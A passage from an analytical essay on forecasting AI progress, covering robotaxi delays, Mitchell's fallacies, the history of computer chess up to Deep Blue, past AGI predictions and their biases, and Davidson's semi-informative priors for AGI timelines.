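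California's ban has a technical cause. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban doesn't apply. Other failures involved equally uncommon situations. CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, mentions cars that passed stopped school buses, entered flooded streets and shut down during a power cut.

Some delay may have been purely legal. In 2016 California still required a trained driver in every autonomous car on public roads. But Kalra and Paddock say only some states had this rule, so a company with a finished car could have launched it elsewhere. A regulator who insisted on 275 million test miles could have caused a longer delay, keeping a perfectly safe car built in 2016 off the market until the late 2020s. Waymo instead gathered much of its evidence while carrying paying passengers, one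 city at a time.

Commercial problems can be hard to separate from technical ones. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. Investors might have waited longer if the cars had needed less remote help and less preparation for each new city. Driving without passengers is more clearly a commercial problem, since human taxi drivers have it too. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September but drove nearly half its miles without a passenger.

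Technical problems seem to have caused the most delay. Money and permits affect how quickly Waymo can add cars, but they don't explain why its cars still drive into roadworks eleven years after Nissan's forecast.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell thinks AI researchers repeatedly expect too much because they misunderstand intelligence. She describes four fallacies.

Researchers often treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Someone who takes a perfect driverless ride around Palo Alto could make the same mistake on a smaller scale, since the remaining work may be different from the work that made the ride possible.

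They also assume that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers long before they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. People don't notice how hard perception is because evolution made them so good at it. Driving consists largely of mental tasks that take a person less than a second, and in 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate almost any such task.

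The third fallacy comes from what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics. If a programmer names a routine "UNDERSTAND", people may believe it understands. Mitchell makes the same complaint about tests named after the skill they are supposed to measure. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is an example from the car industry, because in 2021 the company told California's regulators that the system couldn't drive autonomously.

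Finally, Mitchell objects to the idea that intelligence lies in the brain alone. She cites evidence that human thought depends on the body, emotions and social life, and doubts that researchers can reach human-level AI just by building hardware that matches the brain's computing power.

The second fallacy best explains the forecasts for 2020. The argument about the body is weaker, at least as a guide to dates. Mitchell listed conversational companions, along with driverless cars and housekeeping robots, as technologies that had proved unexpectedly hard, and gave conversation as an example of something that is easy for people and hard for machines. Less than two years later, chatbots with no body became popular with the public. They may not understand conversation as people do, but a forecaster who relied on Mitchell's list would have expected them later than they arrived. The fallacies are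 good reasons to distrust a confident early date, but they don't show which date would be more accurate.

### From driving to AGI

Karpathy expects it to take about ten years to build AI agents that can work like an employee, and says many of his intuitions come from driving. A machine could be better at mathematics than at merging into traffic, so even if AI still struggles with driving, science and management aren't necessarily much further away. Some sceptics draw that stronger conclusion because driving is routine work that most adults can learn. Their argument assumes that tasks are about as hard for machines as they are for people, which is the mistake Mitchell warns against.

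Karpathy's version is harder to dismiss because it is about reliability. Patel offered him several reasons why software might be different. Human drivers make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and few office jobs demand that level of reliability. Developers spent much of the decade teaching cars to perceive their surroundings and respond sensibly to new situations, which today's general models can already do to some extent. A car's computer also has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run. Finally, a company can copy a program at little cost, whereas each new taxi requires another car.

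Karpathy agreed with the last point and called bits "a million times easier" than anything physical. He roughly accepted the point about reaction time, but doubted that general models had solved as much of the perception problem as Patel suggested. He also thought that serious software resembles driving more than people admit, since one mistake can leak millions of people's personal details. He expected legal and social resistance too, and asked what the equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be.

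Neither of them discussed retries, which may be the most important difference. A car can't undo a collision, but an AI program can often retry a task it has failed. Suppose a program completes a task correctly 90% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a test catches every failure. With up to three attempts, it succeeds 99.9% of the time, a gain of two nines without any improvement in the model.

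The gain from retrying depends on the test. If the test accepts all correct work but misses one faulty result in ten, then out of every 1,000 attempts it passes 900 good results and 10 bad ones. About 1.1% of the accepted work is faulty, and further retries don't reduce that share. Attempts are also rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again. Retries should therefore help much more with a program that must pass a thorough set of tests than with a security flaw that nobody notices until someone exploits it.

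## Computer chess

As with driverless cars, early forecasts for computer chess were too optimistic. Early AI researchers expected a computer to become world champion within ten years, and it took forty. But as chess programs improved, many forecasters became more pessimistic, and a computer beat the champion sooner than most of them had guessed.

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture, written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, which predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected computer programs to become a standard form for theories in psychology. They admitted that they had few examples to go on. Several computers could play rudimentary chess, one played a fair game of checkers, and their own program could find proofs of theorems. Conversable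 Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture at length.

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years later than forecast. That delay was far longer than an ordinary overrun. The median delay for nuclear projects, 40%, would have moved the date only from 1967 to 1971.

In his e-mail exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right that a computer would beat the chess champion, but it took longer than the predicted ten years.

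John McCarthy, another founder of the field, made a more modest prediction in 1968. After losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, he told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would, and other AI researchers later joined McCarthy's side. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

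These failures inspired Hofstadter's law, the joke that Erdil used against Kokotajlo's early date for AGI. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) while discussing chess programs. He wrote that people used to say a computer champion was ten years away, and that ten years later it seemed to be more than ten years away.

### From too early to too late

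By then some people had started to make the opposite mistake. Levy wrote in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He had seen no conceptual progress in more than two decades. His first prediction was reasonable, since a machine first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, the year the longer bet would have ended. But in 1997 a computer beat the world champion in a match.

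The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Five years later, Levy asked participants in the world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human champion. Of the 43 answers, which MIRI lists, one was the correct year (1997), thirteen were earlier, and twenty-eight were later, including eleven of 2010 or later. The remaining participant said never. So two-thirds of the participants were too pessimistic, and applying Hofstadter's law to their guesses would have made most of them worse.

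Some experts were still too pessimistic a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue lost their first match in 1996, and McDermott, who had criticized wishful mnemonics in AI research, told his students that computers wouldn't challenge the best players for many years. He admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997).

In 1990, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted almost exactly when a computer would beat the world chess champion. He extended the trend in chess programs' performance, which had risen steadily for two decades, so he didn't have to decide how chess relates to the mind.

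In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the same book as his law, Hofstadter speculated that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone, and that a program that could would have general intelligence and moods. He imagined inviting such a program to play and getting the reply "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes this passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding the idea far-fetched even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight may affect his memory. If Hofstadter had been right, predicting when a program would beat every human at chess would have required predicting when AGI would arrive.

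### How Deep Blue played

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching a tree of possibilities. It considered each legal move, then each reply to that move, then its own answers, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead (six by each side) produces 35¹², or about 3 quintillion, lines of play. Against Kasparov, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second on its longer searches. At that speed, checking every line would take about 850 years.

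The program doesn't need to check most lines. Suppose it has already found a safe move and is considering a second. If it finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, works best when the program looks at strong moves first. In the ideal case, it cuts the number of lines to about its square root, here just under 2 billion, which Deep Blue could search in 15 seconds.

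In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe their chess machine, which in three minutes could search every line about 12 moves deep and some lines much further. It searched deepest where one side kept forcing the other's replies, for example with a series of checks. To make time for this, the team gave up about two moves of depth elsewhere. Ordinary processors searched the first few moves of each line, then passed the resulting positions to 480 chips designed only for chess, which searched the last few.

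No machine could search every chess game to its end, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, which is more than the number of atoms in the known universe, according to Dr. Dobb's. Deep Blue therefore had to score positions in unfinished games. Its chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, gave each a number of points and added them up, a calculation called an evaluation function.

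A rook, for instance, earned points for standing on a column with none of its own pawns in the way. If a pawn was in the way but might soon capture another pawn and leave the column, the rook earned about half the points. Campbell and colleagues say this refinement was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. The team set most of the values by hand. After the 1996 defeat, they decided that the machine searched well enough, and they spent most of their time on the evaluation function.

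Deep Blue also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which four grandmasters compiled and the machine checked overnight. Outside the book, the program slightly favoured moves that had done well in a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. The openings prepared especially for Kasparov never came up.

| Machine | Chess chips | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought (1988) | usually 2 | about 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
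| Deep Blue (1996) | 216 | 50 to 100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 2–4 |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 480 | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

Campbell and colleagues credit the victory to several factors, including the search, the evaluation function and the collection of grandmaster games. The gains from these factors might simply have added up, so this isn't yet evidence of synergy.

Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's conjecture because it could only play chess. The team couldn't even add a feature to its evaluation function without making new chips. Hofstadter's claim was about what the program itself would have to be like, so the refutation holds even though Deep Blue relied on the knowledge of the grandmasters who helped to build it.

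Hofstadter changed his mind before the decisive match. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match with Kasparov, The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He didn't think computers were becoming intelligent. This can look like redefining intelligence to exclude whatever machines master, but whether Deep Blue is intelligent hardly matters for forecasting. Hofstadter's mistake was to assume that a machine would need everything a person uses to play chess.

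### The wrong schedule and the wrong method

A forecaster can misjudge how long a method will take to work, or which method the problem needs. Hofstadter made the second mistake. Simon and Newell probably made both. They wanted computers to solve problems with rules of thumb like those people use, and with their colleague Cliff Shaw they wrote a chess program that imitated grandmasters but took more than an hour to make a move. The survey *ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Kasparov's defeat, attributes their failed forecast to grossly underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model.

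Other programmers were writing simpler chess programs in the 1950s, and tree search eventually won. It had mostly lacked speed, along with many years of refinement. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips, says in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran a thousand times faster.

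When the method is known, the formula for the wait becomes useful. Search speed rose 180-fold between Deep Thought in 1988 and Deep Blue in 1997, or about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. A forecaster in 1988 who expected the champion to lose to a machine ten times slower or faster than Deep Blue would have been about four years too early or too late. Either forecast would have been more accurate than those of most of the people Levy asked.

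Hofstadter couldn't have used this calculation, because he thought no amount of speed would be enough. Levy's remark about conceptual progress suggests a similar view. He was right that the field had few new ideas, but it turned out not to need many.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, make a similar distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, which people can often predict reasonably well for projects other than their own. Insight means a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. They object to forecasts that extend a trend in computing power to the level of the human brain without first showing that AI needs no new insights. In chess, the people who treated the problem as grind were right. But they also had a measure of playing strength that had improved steadily for decades, and MIRI's article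 says the trend in chess may be the only one in software as dependable as the trend in computer hardware.

Even incremental progress needs funding. IBM took up the project in 1989, after two chess machines from Carnegie Mellon University had beaten grandmasters, because it wanted the recognition that would come from beating the champion. Without a sponsor, the trend might have slowed. Better software also reduced the computing power required. MIRI's article cites the program Deep Junior, which played at Kasparov's level in 2003 with a hundredth of the computing power Deep Blue had used six years earlier.

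Hofstadter's mistake is common because people usually judge how hard a task is by how hard they find it. Many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. This general rule behind Moravec's remark about checkers and one-year-olds is now called Moravec's paradox. Chess suits a fast search because it has fixed rules, only 64 squares and a clear winner, but it seems to demand the best of the human mind because few people play it at master level. Driving on a street has none of these advantages for a machine, though most adults can learn to do it.

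Some tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Go is one example. Deep Blue's approach never beat the best Go players, and the program AlphaGo did so only in 2016. The paradox is therefore more useful as a warning than as a way to rank tasks. A forecaster's failure to think of a way to do a task without human-like understanding is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Early dates for human-level AI

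Chess was one of Simon's smaller predictions for computers. In the 1957 lecture he also predicted that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date beyond "in a visible future". In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That forecast failed in 1985, before a computer had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament.

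By 1973, at least, Simon's view wasn't typical of computer scientists. That year Donald Michie, who had hosted the party where Levy made his bet, published a survey asking British and American researchers in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Almost all of them expected it to take at least twenty years, and the most common answer was more than fifty. By most people's reckoning, no machine had met that standard by 2023, so the most common answer was right. People remember Simon's prediction better, perhaps because it is more quotable.

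Armstrong and Sotala tried to study such forecasts systematically, using a collection of 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "2030 to 2050" became 2040. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. When a prediction was about a slightly weaker or much stronger kind of AI and gave no other date, he used its date unchanged.

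Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death. The second is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They found some support for this, with 34 of the 95 predictions falling 16 to 25 years ahead. That is a large share for a ten-year window, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it.

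Muehlhauser suggests a plausible reason for such bunching. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that anything under ten years is too soon without a clear plan, and that anything over fifty sounds overconfident. They therefore choose a date in between, and do the same if asked again a decade later. In 2016 he judged by eye that the median forecast had moved about one year later each year. That trend hasn't continued, since researchers surveyed by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues in 2023 gave a median date 13 years earlier than the 2022 median.

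Armstrong and Sotala also compared experts with non-experts. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and that the two groups' forecasts looked almost identical to each other and to 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. They concluded that experts added nothing. They thought this was unsurprising, because experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts the arrival of AI gets no feedback for decades.

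### A spreadsheet error and a bias towards optimists

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date. It labelled 62 predictions "expert authority", which usually meant an expert's unexplained intuition, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both groups.

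Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's article, calculated median dates for the predictions made since 2000:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
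| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, although the last two medians rest on only six predictions each. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argues that the broader conclusion holds because experts still disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and the psychological case against their expertise is unaffected. That seems a fair reason to distrust any one expert, but it doesn't restore the claim that experts know no more than other people, which depended on comparing the two.

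The resemblance to failed predictions is weak evidence too. AI Impacts (2015) removed duplicates from the collection and found that forecasters before and after 2000 expected roughly similar waits for AI. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to show that AI is "always" twenty years away. The six earliest predictions were unusually optimistic. All gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which had a ½⁶, or 1.6%, probability of happening by chance. The collection also appears to count Michie's survey as a single prediction, even though it covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made individual forecasts before 1980.

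A more serious problem is who makes the predictions. If ten equally well-informed people expect AGI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, their median is 55 years. If only those who expect it within 50 years work on it, the median among AGI researchers will be 30 years, even though joining the field changed nobody's mind. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that something like this happens in AI and could make the researchers' dates too early by decades.

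People with striking views may also be more likely to publish them. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups, which should also capture quieter people. The dates in about half of the surveys were roughly a decade later than those in the statements, and the rest were about the same.

Neither comparison proves a bias, since AGI researchers might expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, and outsiders could be too pessimistic. AI Impacts therefore treats the gaps between the groups as an upper limit on the bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

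In the 1989 chess poll, two-thirds of the participants expected success later than it came. They had entered programs in a world championship, and such enthusiasts might be expected to err on the early side. The poll is therefore a reason not to correct forecasts for optimism automatically. One poll about one game can't outweigh the rest of the evidence, but most of these programmers would have made better forecasts by trusting the steady trend they could already see.

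## Dating a problem of unknown difficulty

Kurzweil had a steady trend to extend when he predicted the date of the chess match, but nobody has an equally dependable measure of progress towards AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) worked out how much a forecaster can say without one. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since been told only how much effort the field made each year and that it hasn't yet built AGI.

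Davidson asked what chance this person should give AGI by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His central answer was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Statisticians call a forecast made before looking at the more detailed evidence a prior.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any sunrises are observed. Under these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise after N in a row is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession.

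The same reasoning works for a run of failures. If each year of research has a chance p of producing AGI, the chance of n failed years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, that is 1 ÷ (n + 1). So before research began, the chance of 64 failures (up to 2020) was 1/65, and the chance of 80 failures (up to 2036) was 1/81. Given the first 64 failures, the chance of 16 more is 65/81, or 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

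But in 1956, the same rule would have put the chance of building AGI at 50% in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast. A forecast that starts much too high will still be too high after 64 failures, because only the failures lower it.

The rule's early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 91% with one-year attempts, 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts.

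People use a version of Laplace's rule when they guess that something which has lasted Y years will last about Y more. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building, which nobody would expect to come down a month later because most buildings last much longer.

### A lower starting chance

Davidson's repair was to keep the constant, unknown yearly chance but replace Laplace's 50% with a lower chance of success in the first year, f. Setting f to 1/300 is like having already seen 299 failures and one success before 1956. The chance of getting through n years without AGI is then 299 ÷ (299 + n), so AGI has an even chance of arriving within the first 299 years. After n failed years, the chance of success within m more is:

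**1 − (1/f − 1 + n) ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + m)**

With f = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Other values of f give these results:

| Chance in first year (f) | Chance within first 100 years | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

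Sceptics often argue that AGI must be far off because decades of research have failed to produce it. In this model, those failures sharply lower an optimist's estimate, from Laplace's 1/2 to 1/66. But the failures barely affect the estimate of someone who started at 1/1000, because that person expected 64 failures. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1.5% chance by 2036 must therefore have thought from the start that it would probably take about a thousand years.

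Nearly everything depends on f, and Davidson chose it by looking at four reference classes:

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 |
| Powerful technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, of which few will arrive in any decade | below 1/100 |
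| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | about 1/170 |

Davidson considers all these arguments weak. The conjectures have the best data but probably the least in common with AGI. His list of successful technologies leaves out the failures, much as the nuclear statistics left out abandoned projects, though he tried to allow for this. His reviewers suggested less encouraging comparisons, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for f, with 1/300 in the middle.

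Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a popular summary of the report, mistakenly gives his best guess for f as 4%. That figure is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from his best guess. An f of 4% would have meant an even chance of AGI by 1980.

Davidson mostly estimated f by judging how often projects of this kind succeed within 50 or 100 years and working backwards, so it hardly matters whether a trial is a year or a month. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the summary calls the model useless because there was no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability of its success. That would be a serious problem if Davidson had needed to judge the events of 1957. The harder problem is that there are no other projects quite like AGI to judge by.

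The starting year matters less than one might expect, because technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world and early years can be given less weight. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted for only 139 to 220 modern ones. With f at 1/100, the chance by 2036 was then 4% to 5%, compared with 8.9% when the count began in 1956. Giving every year since 5000 BC equal weight would cut the chance to about 0.2%.

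AGI may also need several separate advances. Davidson tested how this affects the forecast by splitting AGI into independent components, while keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. With two components, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, because early success is less likely when two things have to go right, so more of the probability falls in later years. The calculation doesn't assume how many components are still missing. If a forecaster knew that three were, and gave each Laplace's 20% chance by 2036, the chance of getting all three would be 0.8%. Barnett and Erdil's disagreement about how many gaps remain therefore matters far more than the fact that AGI has several parts.

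### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do, so Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort to date as one trial. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort AGI requires, and because later discoveries usually take more work than early ones.

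He assumed that total effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI was growing by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so one year of AI research contains as many 1% steps as 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 failed years then count as about 159, and the 16 years up to 2036 count as about 40. With f still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth gives the past failures more weight, but its net effect is to raise the chance of success.

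Davidson also counted increases in the computation behind the largest AI system. To compare computation with research, he used a finding by OpenAI that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings. Total research effort had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

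| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column is for people who think that serious attempts began only when computers approached the power of a brain, and that earlier failures are therefore weak evidence. The central and high figures for computation already give this view half the weight. Davidson's overall 8% combines all three ways of counting, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. His chance of AGI by 2100 was only 20%.

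The figures for computation depend on a forecast of spending. GPT-3, the largest model when Davidson was writing, cost about $4.6 million to train. In his cautious case, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, and computation would also become a hundred times cheaper. Together these changes would increase the computation used in the largest run by 3.3 orders of magnitude in 16 years. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate whose lower end is fourfold growth a year. At that rate, computation would have risen by 3.6 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 2026, passing the cautious forecast for 2036 ten years early.

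### When the difficulty has an upper limit

Davidson's model always leaves a good chance that AGI will take far longer than expected, so it is a poor fit for a forecaster who is fairly sure of an upper limit. Suppose she knows that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ computer operations, and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each order of magnitude is one trial, the model has to put more than half the probability below 10²³ to keep only 10% above 10⁴⁰. If she becomes 95% sure of the limit, more than half falls below 10²¹. She then expects success almost at once only because she is more confident of the upper limit, which is not a good reason.

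In such cases Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior, which spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. This is a natural prior for problems of unknown difficulty. Davidson cites the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has studied how to plan research on such problems. Suppose AGI needs somewhere between today's input and 10¹² times as much. Spreading the probability evenly over the amounts themselves would put 90% of it between 10¹¹ and 10¹² times today's input, because 90% of the range lies there. That is too confident for a forecaster who is unsure of the order of magnitude.

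With the log-uniform prior, the yearly chance is easy to work out. If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next L orders of magnitude, and input grows by g orders a year, each year covers g of the L orders. Its chance of containing the answer is therefore:

**chance per year = g ÷ L**

With g = 1 and L = 12, success has a 1 in 12 chance of coming in each of the next twelve years. If the first year passes without success, eleven orders remain and the chance for the second year rises to 1 in 11. After another failure it rises to 1 in 10, and so on. Each failure makes success in the following year more likely, the opposite of Davidson's model, because the forecaster is sure that the answer lies somewhere in the range. Someone who isn't sure of the upper limit should give this result little weight.

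Slower growth lengthens the wait in the arrival formula, and here it lowers the chance per year. In the earlier example, where growth drops from one order of magnitude a year to a quarter of an order after four years, the chances over a range of 12 orders are:

| Period | Growth (orders a year) | Orders covered | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 4 | 1 | 4 | 33% | 8.3% |
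| Years 5 to 36 | 0.25 | 8 | 67% | 2.1% |

These are the yearly chances a forecaster would give today. If AGI hadn't arrived after four years, eight orders of magnitude would remain, and the chance for the fifth year would be 0.25 ÷ 8, or about 3%. If growth stopped, the chance would fall to zero.

Davidson's effort-based models work in a similar way. If the number of AI researchers stops growing, each further 1% increase in their total work takes longer than the last. With f at 1/300 and the number of researchers constant from 2100, he found a one-third to one-half chance that AGI would take more than 10,000 years. When he counted years instead of effort, that chance was 3%.

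### The argument from evolution

The log-uniform prior needs an upper limit, and evolution might provide one. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding or aiming for it, while engineers are aiming for it and can copy whatever already works. So building AGI should take no more computation than repeating the evolution of the human brain.

Davidson uses Cotra's estimate that simulating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations, 17.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. If the computation AGI requires is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between those two amounts, and the computation used grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the chance of AGI is 3.4% a year.

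In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in this argument. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, so whoever asks will find that it evolved on their own planet, whether it evolved on half of all suitable planets or on one in a trillion. Human existence proves that intelligence is possible but is weak evidence about how many attempts it takes. This is an observation-selection effect, meaning that the evidence is skewed because someone has to exist to observe it.

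If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, engineers who repeated Earth's history would expect to need about a million attempts. That adds six orders of magnitude to the range and lowers the yearly chance from 3.4% to 2.6%. If the odds were one in 10²⁰, the chance would fall only to 1.6%. It falls slowly because the prior gives every order of magnitude the same weight, including the ones engineers will reach first. The selection effect is therefore a good reason to doubt the upper limit but a much weaker reason to rule out AGI soon.

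Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of them were clever. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever, so the cleverness of octopuses suggests that evolution can reach that level fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. It doesn't show how hard it was for nervous systems to evolve, or how hard the last step to human intelligence was.

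A commenter under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies similar reasoning to forecasters. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, most of them will live shortly before it does. If the number doubles every five years, for instance, about half of them will first take an interest in the last five. Someone asking now should therefore expect AGI to be near. But interest could peak and collapse before AGI arrives, in which case most of the people who ever ask could be living decades before it.

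### Growing inputs and missing ideas

Shulman has also argued that AGI is unusually likely to arrive during the current boom, because the inputs to AI research are growing much faster than they used to and can't keep up that pace for long. By Davidson's figures, training GPT-3 in 2020 took nearly 18 orders of magnitude more computation than a dollar bought in 1956, an average growth of about 0.28 orders a year. The recent rate is more than twice that. Much of the increase has come from higher spending, which is limited. Six more tenfold increases in spending after GPT-3 would bring the cost of training one model to $4.6 trillion.

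Once spending levels off, growth has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Davidson forecasts that cheaper chips will add 0.125 orders of magnitude a year. With a range of 12 orders, the chance of AGI would be 5% a year during the boom and 1% afterwards. But algorithms would presumably keep improving. If they improve as fast as they did in image recognition, which adds about 0.23 orders a year, the chances rise to 7% and 3%. AGI is still more likely in a boom year than in a later one, but by a factor of a little over two instead of five.

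This argument assumes that AGI mainly needs more of what the boom supplies. The missing input may instead be ideas about how minds learn and form concepts. Companies can buy chips much faster than anyone can produce such ideas, especially if each idea depends on the last. Hiring a thousand people to enlarge existing models may not help. Someone who takes this view can accept all the figures about computation and still expect a long wait. They might even think AGI is more likely after the boom, when researchers can no longer rely on larger models and return to basic questions.

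Evolution produced intelligence without having any ideas, which is some evidence that building AGI doesn't require deep ones. But evolution worked across a vast variety of bodies, brains and environments, and engineers who leave out that variety to save computation may be leaving out something essential. Computer chess also needed few new ideas, but its programmers already had a method that would eventually beat the best human players, and people disagree about whether today's methods will work for everything AGI has to do.

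The log-uniform formula can't settle this because the two sides use g to mean different things. One side means the growth of computation, which forecasters can measure, while the other means the growth of understanding, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Progress that the model ignores

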